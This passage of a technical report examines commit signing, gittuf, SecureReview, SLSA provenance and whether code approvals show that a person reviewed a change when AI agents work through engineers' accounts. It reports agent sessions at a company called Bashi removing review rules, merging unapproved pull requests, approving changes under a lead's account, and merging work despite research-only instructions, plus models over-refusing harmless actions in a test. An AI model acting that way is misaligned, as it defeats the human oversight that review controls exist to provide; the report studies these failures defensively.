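A commit signed in the agent's own name at least accurately shows where it came from. GitHub's general policy is to verify a bot's signature only if the request contains no custom author or committer information, so a bot cannot put a colleague's name on a commit and still get the verified badge through this route.

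If an agent works on an engineer's computer and its session can use the engineer's signing key, GitHub will show the agent's commits as Verified under the engineer's name. The signature still helps to exclude outsiders who don't have the key, but it doesn't show whether the engineer or the agent made the commit. If the agent makes 80 of every 100 commits signed with that key, the chance that the engineer made any particular one is 20%, and checking the signature doesn't change that.

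Reusing keys makes it more likely that an agent can sign commits as the engineer. GitHub allows developers to sign with the same SSH key they use to log in, so an agent with access to that key for pushing code may also be able to sign with it. Gitsign avoids the long-lived key, but an agent that can use the engineer's login can still sign as the engineer.

People share keys too. Among keys that had signed for exactly two author identities, Mockus found 32,192 cases in which an existing database treated the two as different people. In 72% of these, the identities shared no name or distinctive email detail, and Mockus concluded that two people were sharing a key. Some could be one person with two unrelated aliases, but either way it is unsafe to assume that each key belongs to one identifiable person.

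### How often people sign and check

Even a well-protected key is of little use if nobody checks the signatures. The best evidence on this is *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), for which Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. They recruited six from the organising committee of KubeCon, a large cloud software conference, and the rest through industry contacts and recommendations. The practitioners had 2 to 27 years of experience. The table shows how many described signing at each stage, and how many described checking those signatures before the next one.

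| Stage | Signed | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own source code | 14 (3 of them called it optional) | 4, before the build |
| The built program | 14 | 2, before deployment |
| The final product | 18 | Difficult to determine |

Only three interviewees reported checking signatures on software from other suppliers. One, at a company that makes developer tools, thought everyone on the team signed their commits but said nobody really verified them, and doubted that much would happen if somebody stopped signing.

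Teams mostly relied on code review, tests and vulnerability scans instead. This is reasonable if the main worry is bad code, because a signature is not evidence of quality. But a team can't use these methods to confirm that the code entering the build is the code its developers signed. Interviewees complained most often about managing keys, including getting public keys to the people who need them, which may partly explain why so few checked signatures.

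The study is small, and its interviewees were mostly security specialists, so ordinary teams probably check even less. Newer studies measure how often developers sign commits, but not how often anyone checks the verification result. Sharma and Kancherla analysed five years of commits in 60 popular GitHub repositories, excluding those made by bots or through GitHub's website, and found that only about 10% were verified. The figure was 28% in security projects but under 3% in machine-learning projects. Signing rose in the year after GitHub introduced its badges in April 2021 and then declined.

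GitHub's rule requiring signed commits makes signature checking automatic, at least when code enters a branch. Anyone who later builds or runs the code must check again or trust GitHub's result.

### Signatures as long-term records

An approval system may need to rely on a signature for only the few hours between signing and merging, but an investigator may want to rely on it ten years later, when its algorithm may no longer be secure. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones for the signature algorithms now in common use. Someone could then forge a commit in a former employee's name and backdate it.

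On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to algorithms that resist quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new national security systems must use these algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. US agencies said recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. The NSA's steps include reissuing certificates and re-signing software. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes these steps as part of a phased programme that will take months or years.

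Re-signing a Git commit changes its digest, because the signature is part of the commit. The digest of every commit that descends from it changes too, so approvals tied to the old digests no longer match. A maintainer can instead leave the old commit unchanged and sign a new tag, which is a separate object that identifies the commit by its digest. In most repositories, the tag still depends on SHA-1.

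A new signature also cannot prove who made the old one, so the team has to add the new signature, or save other evidence of the original check, before the old algorithm fails. GitHub's timestamped verification records can serve as that evidence for anyone who trusts GitHub. The replacement algorithms may also need replacing, so records that have to last for decades should allow for more than one change of algorithm. Otto reports that Anthropic's recent research weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new US signature standards, without producing a practical attack.

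## Signing the review itself

Developers sign commits before anyone reviews them, so a commit signature is not evidence of review. On most code-hosting platforms, the only record of the review is in the platform's own database. Someone who clones a repository (downloads it with its history) gets the files and commits, but not the approvals or the review rules that applied at each merge. An auditor who wants to know whether two people approved a release therefore has to trust the platform's records.

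*Towards verifiable web-based code review systems*, by Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues, describes how a compromised review server could abuse this trust by raising a reviewer's score, hiding an objection, counting approvals of an earlier version or lowering the number of approvals a merge needs. In one example, a reviewer gives +1 to the second version of a change and approves only the third, which fixes a security flaw. If the server turns the +1 into a +2, the team merges the version with the flaw. Signed commits do not reveal the substitution, because every commit is genuine.

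An AI agent may be able to bypass review without compromising the server. At Bashi, agents working through an administrator's account could suspend the review rules.

The systems SecureReview and gittuf store a signed review policy and signed approvals in the repository, so that people outside the forge can check the approvals against the policy.

### SecureReview

SecureReview (Afzali et al., 2023) is a Chrome extension for GitHub and Gerrit that needs no changes to either server. The project owner first signs the review policy, which consists of the rules and the public keys of everyone allowed to review. The signature also has to cover files that affect reviews indirectly. On GitHub, these include the list of code owners and a settings file that can hide chosen files from the diff reviewers see. The extension stores the policy's signature on the review server, so an auditor has to fetch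 it from there as well as copy the repository.

Each review becomes a signed record, called a review unit, that contains the verdict, any comments, and the reviewer's name and email address. The reviewer's signature covers these details and the signature on the previous review, which links the reviews in a chain. If a change receives three reviews, nobody can edit or remove the second without breaking its link to the third.

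On GitHub, the extension puts each review unit in the message of a new commit, which the reviewer signs. The new commit has the same files as the reviewed version, so the diff doesn't change. A rule that ties approvals to the diff would therefore keep earlier approvals, but a rule that ties them to the latest commit would cancel them whenever someone added a review.

The signed commit around a review unit binds the review to the code because it includes the tree's digest. The review unit's own signature does not cover a digest of the code. This matters after a squash, which Afzali and colleagues recommend on GitHub to avoid filling the history with review commits. The extension copies the review units into the final commit, either with their signatures or, to save space, without them. If the signatures are kept, an auditor can confirm what the reviewers decided and in what order. But unless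 the original commits survive, the auditor has to trust that whoever merged the change attached those decisions to the code they were about.

Before merging, the extension verifies every signature and the chain, and checks that the reviews satisfy the policy. An auditor can repeat these checks later with the repository and the signed policy. Afzali and colleagues timed the extension on five repositories per platform, excluding the time to upload the resulting commits.

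| Operation | GitHub | Gerrit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and store a review | 0.61–0.69 seconds | 0.36–0.37 seconds |
| Check and merge a change with four reviews | 1.16–1.94 seconds | 0.40–0.42 seconds |

Verifying the latest 69 commits (the average number in a release) in each of 100 popular repositories took a median of 0.91 seconds.

A review takes up 572 bytes with its signature and 58 without. Four signed reviews add about 2.3 kilobytes to a merge, which Afzali and colleagues put at less than 0.06% of the size of even a small repository. But a thousand such merges would add about 2.3 megabytes before compression, more than half the size of the smallest GitHub project they tested.

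SecureReview's main weakness is that the server can discard the most recent reviews in the chain before the merge, and the remaining ones still pass every check. The last review could be the objection that should have stopped the merge. The reviewer might notice its absence, but an auditor with only the repository would not. Afzali and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a separate log of developers' actions, and gittuf is built around such a log.

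### gittuf's policy and signature thresholds

gittuf keeps the rules, approvals and a history of pushes in the repository. Its design assumes that any one participant may be compromised, including a developer, a bot or the forge.

The policy starts with a root of trust, which lists the repository owners' keys and sets a threshold, the minimum number of them that must sign any change to it. Below the root, rule files specify whose keys may change particular branches, tags and files, and how many signatures each change needs. Yelgundhalli and colleagues give an example policy for a company with two mobile apps:

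| Protected item | Signatures needed | Keys that count |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | 2 | Three owners' keys |
| Main rule file | 2 | Three other keys |
| `main` and `prod` branches | 2 | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| Core libraries | 2 | Carol, Helen, Ilda |
| iOS app's files | 1 | Alice, plus Dana and George through Alice |
| Android app's files | 1 | Bob, plus Eric and Frank through Bob |

Alice can let other people change the iOS files but can't give anyone, including herself, rights over the Android files. With a threshold of two out of three, a thief with one key can't change `main` alone, and the team can still change it if one person loses a key.

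A threshold counts keys, though, and an agent may be able to use more than one. gittuf ignores a second signature from the same key, but an agent with access to both Alice's and Bob's keys could meet the threshold for `main` without either person taking part. If the team listed an agent's own key in place of Carol's, one person and the agent could meet the threshold together. That would not satisfy SLSA's highest source level, which requires review by two trusted persons.

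At Bashi, someone suspended the rules through one administrator's account. The thresholds for changing the policy itself make this harder. Under the example policy, weakening the rule for `main` takes two signatures, and every developer can see the change afterwards.

A team still has to write the rules carefully. According to gittuf's design document, last modified in May 2025, the policy contains only restrictions, so if a branch has no rule, gittuf accepts changes to it from any key. If a team creates a release branch and forgets to protect it, a successful verification won't reveal the mistake. New users also need a trustworthy way to get the first set of owners' keys. They can get the keys separately or trust whatever keys come with their first copy of the repository.

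### The reference state log

A commit's signature doesn't cover the branch that points to it, so gittuf keeps a reference state log that records where each branch should point. In Git, a reference is a named pointer such as a branch or tag.

Whenever a developer pushes, gittuf adds an entry to the log with the branch's name, the new commit's digest and the digest of the previous log entry. The developer signs the entry. The log also records each change to the policy and each new set of approvals, so a verifier can work out which rules and approvals applied to any push.

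This ordering helps when a developer leaves. After the team removes the developer's key from the policy, gittuf rejects new signatures made with that key but still accepts earlier ones, because the policy at that time included the key. Developers can't delete a mistaken entry, so they add a signed annotation that revokes it, and both stay in the log.

### What a gittuf approval covers

In an example from Yelgundhalli and colleagues, `main` is at commit A, and a developer proposes two new commits, B and C. The policy requires two signatures. Suppose Alice approves the change and Bob merges it. Alice signs an approval attestation with three fields:

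- the branch, `main`
- its previous revision, commit A
- the digest of the resulting tree, meaning all the files as they are in commit C

The approval identifies the result by its tree because the merge commit's digest is not yet known. That digest depends on details such as the commit's creation time, but Git can compute the merged files before the commit exists, so Alice can approve those exact files.

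Naming the previous revision in the approval stops anyone from reusing the approval later. Suppose `main` moves from C to a version that fixes a security flaw. An approval that named only the branch and the tree could authorise a return to C's files, undoing the fix. Alice's approval covers only a move from A, so it doesn't authorise a move from the fixed version back to C.

When Bob pushes the merge, his signature on the log entry counts as the first of the two approvals. The verifier looks for a second approval that matches the branch, the previous revision and the tree.

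| What Bob pushes | Does Alice's approval match? | Valid signatures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved files | Yes | 2 of 2 | Passes |
| The approved files with a reworded commit message | Yes, because the tree is the same | 2 of 2 | Passes |
| The approved files plus one line | No, because the tree is different | 1 of 2 | Fails |
| The approved change, after `main` has moved from A to D | No, because the previous revision is D | 1 of 2 | Fails |

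In the failing cases, Alice's signature is genuine but is for a different change. The last row shows the strict behaviour, which most forges avoid because it makes Alice approve again no matter what D changed.

If such a rule had applied to Bashi's branches on 14 October, the first of the seven merges would have matched its approval and the other six would have failed.

The approval covers the final files but not the intermediate commits. If commit B adds a password to a file and commit C removes it, C's tree doesn't contain the password and the approval matches, but anyone who looks at B in the history can still read it.

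### Checking and undoing a push

gittuf can run on a developer's computer, a build server or the forge. One honest verifier is enough to detect a violation, so an attacker who controls the forge can't hide a bad push from developers who check for themselves.

Verifying the log can reveal a bad push but doesn't block it. The forge still controls who can push, and developers usually verify changes after downloading them. If an agent merges an unapproved change and the deployment system doesn't check it, the code could be running before anyone sees a warning. A deployment system that verifies the log first can stop the deployment.

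To undo a bad push, a developer revokes its log entry and adds a new commit with the last valid set of files. Later entries on the same branch must also be revoked, even if each had the right signatures, because they build on unapproved code. The new commit gives everyone something to download. If the branch moved back to the old commit instead, a computer that already had the bad one might treat it as newer work and keep it.

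### What gittuf costs

Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on the repositories of Git itself and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. For Git, they protected the main branch and the releases. For Kubernetes, they protected the main branch and then added 30 rules covering almost 12,000 files and more than 2,400 contributors' keys.

gittuf's records increased the compressed size of the Git repository by 3.62% and of Kubernetes by 1.51%. Without compression, the increases were 0.70% and 1.85%.

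| Repository and rules | Time to verify 10 pushes | Time to verify 1,000 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Git, branch and tag rules | 0.69 seconds | 1.49 seconds |
| Kubernetes, branch rule only | 0.95 seconds | 22.1 seconds |
| Kubernetes, branch and file rules | 2.86 seconds | 412.7 seconds |

The slowest average was 0.59 seconds per push, for Kubernetes with file rules. A developer who updates every day would hardly notice. But 1,000 pushes took almost seven minutes, which would be a nuisance for a build server that starts from scratch each time, especially if agents push often. The tests ran on a single machine, and Yelgundhalli and colleagues did not report a separate time for checking approvals.

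### Limits and adoption

gittuf gives full protection only if every developer uses it. Pushes from people using ordinary Git create no log entries, so the server could misrepresent where a branch points until a gittuf user next pushes to it. The design also doesn't deal with a server that keeps showing somebody an old copy of the repository. Yelgundhalli and colleagues expect developers to notice this quickly because they talk to each other by email and chat. That expectation is weaker for a repository where most of the activity comes from agents.

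Approvals also inherit any weakness in SHA-1 if the repository still uses it. The project's plans in 2025 included support for moving away from SHA-1.

gittuf does not always follow its design. The design calls for a developer's computer to check new log entries automatically when it downloads them, but as of May 2025, gittuf did not do this. A more serious flaw became public in 2026 and is listed in OSV, a public vulnerability database, as *GO-2026-5683* (2026), dated 25 June. When the policy changed, gittuf checked that enough of the current owners had signed the new version, but not that the version was new. According to Debian's bug report, someone with push access to the log could bring back an old policy that the same owners had once signed. The approval format guards against this kind of reuse with its previous-revision field, but the policy check had no equivalent. Version 0.14.0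 fixed the flaw.

gittuf has moved beyond a research prototype. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced that the project had reached its beta stage and been promoted to the second stage of OpenSSF's programme. Some projects at OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation use it, and the financial data company Bloomberg has run a pilot. Debian, a Linux distribution, has packaged it since December 2024. These are signs of interest rather than wide use, and a tool whose policy check needed a security fix in 2026 is still maturing.

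Many teams will find it easiest to start with gittuf's GitHub App, which lets reviewers keep using GitHub's approve button. When someone approves a pull request, the app adds an approval attestation to the repository and a check to the pull request that shows whether the approvals so far satisfy the gittuf policy. It can also record that someone has dismissed an approval. OpenSSF hosts a version for public repositories, and organisations can run their own.

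The app is convenient, but it signs the attestation with its own key. gittuf's owners-only command for adding the app puts that key in the root of trust, and verifiers then use it to check approvals from GitHub. The signature therefore shows that the app recorded an approval from a GitHub account, not that the reviewer signed anything. If an agent approves a change through an engineer's account, the app will record a valid approval from the engineer. The team also has to trust GitHub to report approvals correctly, which gittuf was designed partly to avoid. The signature still prevents anyone from editing the record later without detection.

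### SLSA's provenance and summaries

SLSA asks the platform itself to produce the evidence. From Level 2 of its Source track, the platform must issue source provenance for each new revision on a protected branch. This is a signed account of when the branch changed, who changed it and which controls were in force. The platform has to create it at the time of the change, since an account written months later would be much less credible. (Build provenance, a separate record, covers how a program was made from the source.)

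SLSA leaves the format to each platform because GitHub and Gerrit have different processes and so produce different evidence. A platform might issue one attestation about the code review, another about how the participants logged in and a third about test results.

Few users will want to interpret all of these, so SLSA also defines a verification summary. An authority with access to the evidence issues it, and the main fields in SLSA's example are:

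| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Revision | The commit's digest, beginning 9a04d1 |
| Branches | `main` and `release_1.0` |
| Verifier | The service that checked the evidence |
| Policy | The rules it applied |
| Result | Passed |
| Level | SLSA Source Level 3 |

Someone who downloads the code compares its digest with the one in the summary, checks the signature and decides whether the verifier is trustworthy. They don't need access to the review discussion.

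The example passes at Level 3, one below the level that requires review by two people. Version 1.2 of the specification lists permitted values for this field only up to Level 3, probably by oversight. Organisations can add their own properties, such as one for human review, but the organisations themselves define what these mean.

SLSA treats provenance as a statement of fact from the platform's point of view. A signature protects that statement from later changes, but a platform compromised when it issues the statement can sign something false. gittuf requires less trust in the platform, as long as reviewers sign with their own keys, because a compromised platform can't produce their signatures. SLSA accepts gittuf as one way to manage identities and protect branches.

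### What an append-only log adds

A signed record is of little use if the only party holding it can delete it. An append-only log makes tampering detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one. In a log of ten entries, changing the fifth changes its hash, so the sixth no longer matches. An attacker would have to recreate entries six to ten to repair the chain, which in gittuf's log requires the private keys of everyone who signed them.

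Removing entries from the end of the log breaks no links. If a server shows only the first eight entries, the chain still looks complete to a newcomer. The developer who signed the ninth entry would notice, as would anyone who had already downloaded it. The log's protection therefore depends on other people holding copies and comparing them.

If the log is public, people outside the organisation can hold those copies too. This makes it much harder for a server to show one history to developers and another to customers, because a developer and a customer who compare copies will find the difference. gittuf's log is as public as the repository it belongs to, so only insiders can watch the log of a private repository.

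Some projects won't want to publish their reviews. Afzali and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each review and revealing the text only when an auditor asks. The hash would need some random data mixed in. Otherwise, someone could hash likely reviews, such as a bare "Approve", until one matched.

If an investigator learns that a key was misused, the log lets them find every approval signed with that key and know that nobody has removed entries from the middle of the record. The log cannot improve the approvals themselves. If a reviewer approved a dangerous change without reading it, the log preserves that approval as reliably as a careful one.

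### Two repository compromises

Yelgundhalli and colleagues compared gittuf's design with seven past attacks and concluded that it would protect against all of them. They did this on paper, without replaying the attacks, and assumed that the projects were already using gittuf. Two of the cases show what signed records can detect.

In the 2021 PHP attack, the attacker compromised the server that hosted the code and added two malicious commits under the names of two maintainers. Other contributors caught the commits because they didn't understand the changes. With gittuf, the attacker could still have put the commits on the server, but could not have signed valid log entries for them without an authorised developer's key. Verification would have failed for the next developer who ran it, however innocent the code looked. SecureReview's audit would also have failed, because it requires a valid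 signature on every commit.

In 2018, an attacker obtained the password of an administrator of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, removed every developer's access to the project's GitHub organisation, and pushed malicious changes. GitHub's review rules are little help in such a case because an administrator can change them. A gittuf policy that required two owners' signatures would have stayed in force, and the malicious pushes would have failed verification. But gittuf would not have stopped the attacker from locking the developers out, and users who downloaded the code without verifying it would still have received the malicious version.

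Both attackers controlled an account or server but apparently not the developers' signing keys. An agent running on an engineer's computer may have no special power over the forge but be able to use the engineer's key. Any log entries and approvals it signed with that key would pass verification.

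## Showing that a person gave the approval

An approval can contain the right digest and still come from the AI whose work a person should have checked. For example, one agent session (a single run of an agent) could use Bob's account to change how a shop calculates refunds, and another session could approve the change through Alice's account. Every check would pass because the merged code matches the approved code byte for byte and the approval comes from an authorised account that isn't the author's, but neither Alice nor Bob may have seen the change.

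### The Bashi AI audit

Manji found no earlier study of how far a team could rely on these approval records as evidence. Bashi was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of how a company protects its clients' data, and had chosen approval by a second person as evidence that it controlled changes.

Manji audited all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July 2026, when the team created the repository, and 16 October. For each one, a script used GitHub's records to check whether, before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact final commit and the required tests had passed on that commit. The results below leave out 63 pull requests from the bot that updates libraries.

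| Period | State of the review rule | Merges | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | In force, but suspended around some merges | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October | In force throughout on the main and production branches | 273 | 267 |

The six failures in the last period were the merges of 14 October into unprotected branches.

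Manji then compared GitHub's records with about 2,240 saved session files to find the commands that had submitted each approval and merge. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, all through agent sessions. Most of these approvals went through a script that first confirmed that every test had passed on the latest commit. The script bound each approval to the right version but could not ensure that a person had decided to approve it.

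Of the 263 merges into main in the last period, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71, or 27%, rested only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those, the change also carried a marker of agent involvement, such as a co-author line. GitHub showed these 57 as one colleague reviewing another's work, although agents had worked on both the change and the approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

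GitHub recorded the account, version and time. The transcripts also showed which session had sent the command, and sometimes that a model had reviewed the code first. Neither source showed whether Manji had read the change or made the decision, so the 71 cases don't prove that no person decided.

The 192 merges approved through engineers' accounts are uncertain too, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer described using agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings and deciding what to post. A person made that decision, but Manji points out that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

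The team was small, and the last period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, managed both surveyed engineers and wrote the paper with Claude's help. No outside auditor has assessed the evidence. The count of 71 is still fairly credible because it comes from saved records and reflects badly on the person reporting it. The 27% is a poor guide to other companies because it depends heavily on how one technical lead chose to work.

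### Separate identities for agents

If agents have their own accounts, their approvals appear under their own names. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so the review rule also has to exclude agents' approvals. Manji suggests requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as code owners, so that agents can still comment and merge but can't satisfy the rule.

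This doesn't show that a person gave the approval if agents can also use the people's accounts. When Manji finished writing, three days after the study period, Bashi had not tested the arrangement and its agents were still using the lead's account. Manji mentions another project that found the same problem and then gave its agent a separate identity in October 2026.

When a developer asks GitHub's Copilot coding agent for a pull request, the developer can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval toward the required number. Someone else has to approve, so that the person who requested the change doesn't also give the supposedly independent second opinion. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that every commit names the developer who assigned the task as a co-author, which makes it easier to trace who requested the change.

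By default, a person must also approve before GitHub runs a repository's automated workflows on the agent's changes, because these workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this requirement off to get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

These restrictions depend on GitHub being able to identify a change as its own agent's work. If a developer runs another company's agent under their own login, GitHub treats that agent's work as the developer's.

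### Keeping agents away from the rules

An agent that can change the review rule can bypass it. On 25 September, an agent session at Bashi extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed it. That session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts.

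Written instructions did little to prevent this. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Technical controls fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections that the team later wrote for its agents. Manji recommends letting only people change the protection settings and logging who made each change and why.

Restricting the settings to people means giving agents credentials without administrator permissions. GitHub lets administrators use its API to change some settings for Copilot's reviews, including how thorough the reviews are and whether they use a repository's own instructions. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an app or a limited access token can change the repository-level settings if it has permission to write administrative settings, but neither can change the settings for a whole organisation. An agent that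 only needs to write code should not have permission to write administrative settings.

Removing an agent's access to the settings shows that the agent could not have suspended the rule, but it does not show that a person gave a particular approval.

### Keys that need a touch, PIN or fingerprint

Some keys sign only after someone does something physical. A security key is a small device that holds a private key and normally gives software no way to copy it. A passkey uses similar technology, often built into a phone or laptop, mainly for logging in to websites. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for both, a login works as follows:

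1. The website sends a random value, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.
2. The device waits for a touch or, if the website requires it, a PIN, fingerprint or face scan.
3. The device signs the random value along with a record of which check it made.
4. The website verifies the signature and reads the record.

The fingerprint or PIN stays on the device, and the website learns only that the check succeeded. The kinds of credential give different evidence about the person:

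| Credential | What a valid use shows |
|---|---|
| Password, access token or ordinary signing key | Someone, or some software, had access to it |
| Key that needs a touch | Someone was at the device and touched it |
| Key that needs a PIN or biometric check | Someone who knew the PIN, or whose fingerprint or face the device recognised, was there |

Websites usually ask for a passkey only at login. Afterwards, the browser or command-line tool holds a token that works without using the passkey again, and an agent with access to that token can approve changes as that person. Bashi's sessions submitted approvals through GitHub's command-line tool and API, so requiring a passkey at login would probably not have stopped them.

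A touch is evidence of an approval only if the system requires one for each approval. OpenSSH, one of the programs Git can use for signing, has supported security keys since 2020 and requires a touch for each signature by default. Other designs use a passkey to sign the details of a single action. The verifier also needs evidence that a genuine device holds the key, because software imitating one could report a touch that never happened. Organisations can accept only approved device models and require each device to prove its make at registration.

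Even then, the signature shows that somebody was present and agreed to sign, not that they paid attention or understood the change. A reviewer can touch a key 40 times a day without reading any of the changes. A typical security key has no screen, so the reviewer depends on the computer to show what they are signing. One of Bashi's engineers described approving an unchanged diff again after a branch update as "close to zero effort". Requiring a touch for each approval would add a second or two without making the reviewer think more about the change.

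### Copilot's own approvals

Since 1 September 2026, teams have been able to let an AI approve changes under its own name. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced the feature as a public preview. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but this assessment doesn't count toward the required approvals. If administrators turn the feature on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts.

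The feature is off by default. A company can block it everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations. Each organisation can turn it on for all or some repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide. Those administrators can also limit it to certain file paths, for example allowing Copilot to approve changes to help pages but not to login code.

A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, and someone can then request another review. GitHub's documentation states this without conditions, whereas an administrator has to turn on dismissal for people's approvals. If that is accurate, Copilot's approvals are bound more strictly by default than a person's. But the announcement says the dismissal works "just like a human reviewer's", so it may depend on the same setting.

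Binding doesn't stop someone who submits a change from also editing the instructions Copilot uses to review it. Repositories can contain these review instructions, and GitHub has Copilot read them from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. When an agent writes the change, a sensible precaution is to keep the instruction files outside the paths Copilot may approve, so that a person has to approve any change to them.

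The main argument for AI approvals is the volume of code changes. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people. Under that pressure, people may approve changes they haven't read. An approval labelled as Copilot's at least accurately shows who approved the change. In November, GitHub added fields that identify Copilot's reviews, so an auditor can separate them from people's, which nobody could do with the 71 approvals at Bashi.

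The argument against letting Copilot approve pull requests is that a rule requiring one approval no longer implies that a person decided anything. Someone who sees that a repository requires approval also has to check the Copilot settings, including which paths they covered at the time, to know whether a person had to give it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article for the German site KIberblick, considers the feature better designed than the headline suggests but advises teams to talk to someone outside development before turning it on. Copilot may also be reviewing an AI's work. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), it has been able since August to automatically review pull requests by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. A team that uses both features should check whether Copilot's approval counts on those pull requests.

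Anthropic introduced a similar feature on 23 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*. Its rules distinguish people from the AI more clearly. A policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each path and, separately, whether Claude may approve. The policy comes from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

A team can still remove people from the process by mistake. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that the author can count as one of the required people, so a policy that requires one person may mean that nobody else looks at the change. If the policy requires no people, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone seeing it. Allowing Claude to approve doesn't by itself start a code review, so Claude may approve an unreviewed change.

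### Trusted persons and trusted robots

SLSA's highest source level gives an exact rule for distinguishing these approvals. It requires two trusted persons to agree to each change, and a trusted person must be human. The table applies this rule to the cases above.

| Who proposed the change | Who approved it | Trusted persons who agreed | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | Another engineer | 2 | Yes |
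| An engineer | Copilot | 1 | No |
| Copilot's agent | One engineer | 1 | No |
| Copilot's agent | Two engineers | 2 | Yes |
| An agent using Bob's account | An agent using Alice's account | Unknown, though GitHub shows 2 | Nobody can tell |

The case in the third row can occur even though GitHub restricts its own agent. If a repository requires one approval, someone other than the requester has to give it, but the requester may never have reviewed the code. If the requester does review and approve the code, SLSA would count both people, while GitHub counts only one.

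SLSA lets trusted robots act only in "explicitly defined contexts", which Copilot's path limits resemble. It also requires that nobody be able to influence the robot on their own. Copilot fits this requirement less well, because the author of a change can edit the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing that change, even without access to Copilot's code. An organisation can exempt a trusted robot from the two-person rule, but the robot never counts as one of the two people. For example, a team could openly exempt changes to its help pages and let Copilot approve them alone, but it could not count Copilot's approval of a payment change as the second person's approval.

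## Showing the reviewer what the hash covers

Two trusted reviewers can approve the right version of a change and still misunderstand what it does. The digest covers the artifact's bytes, but reviewers judge a page that software generates from those bytes, often alongside an AI-written description. If the page leaves out a line that deletes customer records, their approval still covers that line.

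### What you see is what you sign

Digital signature researchers studied this problem before AI agents existed, mainly for legally binding documents. They call the requirement "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out that nobody can meet it literally, because a signer never sees a document's bits, only one of the many ways a computer could display them.

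They divide the problem in two. The display and the signing device must receive the same bits, which a well-designed system can ensure. The display must also turn those bits into something that means the same to everyone who relies on the signature. As a formula, this is

*S*(doc) ≡ *V*(doc)

where doc is the document's bits, *S* is everything the signer's computer does to display them, *V* is the same for anyone who later checks the signature, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The formula has to hold on any computer, at any time after the signing. The two displays don't have to look identical. Lioy and colleagues give the example of an order sent by fax, which is still valid if the copy is poor, provided that the recipient can read it completely and unambiguously.

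A document with active content can break this rule. Suppose a contract calculates its price from the current date and shows €10,000 on the day of signing and €50,000 a month later. The bytes and digest are the same on both days, so the signature stays valid. One remedy is to sign only formats without active content, such as plain text, but that excludes many documents people need to sign. Another is a secure viewer, which would have to handle every format.

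The reviewer's and auditor's screens can agree and still mislead both people if they hide the same line. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a paper on approving AI agents' actions, therefore requires both that the displays agree and that different actions never produce the same display.

A correct signature gives false assurance if the reviewer misread the artifact. Suppose the artifact deletes customer records and the reviewer didn't notice. The signature is still strong evidence that a named person approved those exact bytes, so anyone who checks it later will conclude that the reviewer accepted the deletion.

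### Descriptions written by an AI

Reviewers often read a change's description before its code. GitHub stores a pull request's description in a database, separately from the commit, so the commit hash doesn't cover it and someone can rewrite it after approval without changing the diff. If a reviewer approves a change because it is described as "Tidy up currency formatting", the approval still covers the whole diff, including any line that raises the refund limit from €100 to €1,000.

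The safeguard is to generate the main display from the artifact itself and to label the AI's text as the AI's. For code, a diff does the first part because the forge computes it from the files. For agents' actions, Kodathala and colleagues built a display from the action that would run and put the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted. When they asked 15 language models to act as approvers, a display generated from the real action raised the share of bad actions caught from 30% to 98%. With that display, the models also wrongly refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled bad ones, mostly citing placeholder text in the test items. The researchers tested no people, so the result doesn't show how often a human reviewer would catch the same bad actions.

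Labels only work if the platform can identify who wrote the text, which it can't when an agent posts through an engineer's account. An AI-written summary of a diff can also omit the refund limit, by mistake or deliberately. It can help a reviewer decide which files to read first, but it can't replace reading them.

### Characters that hide or reorder code

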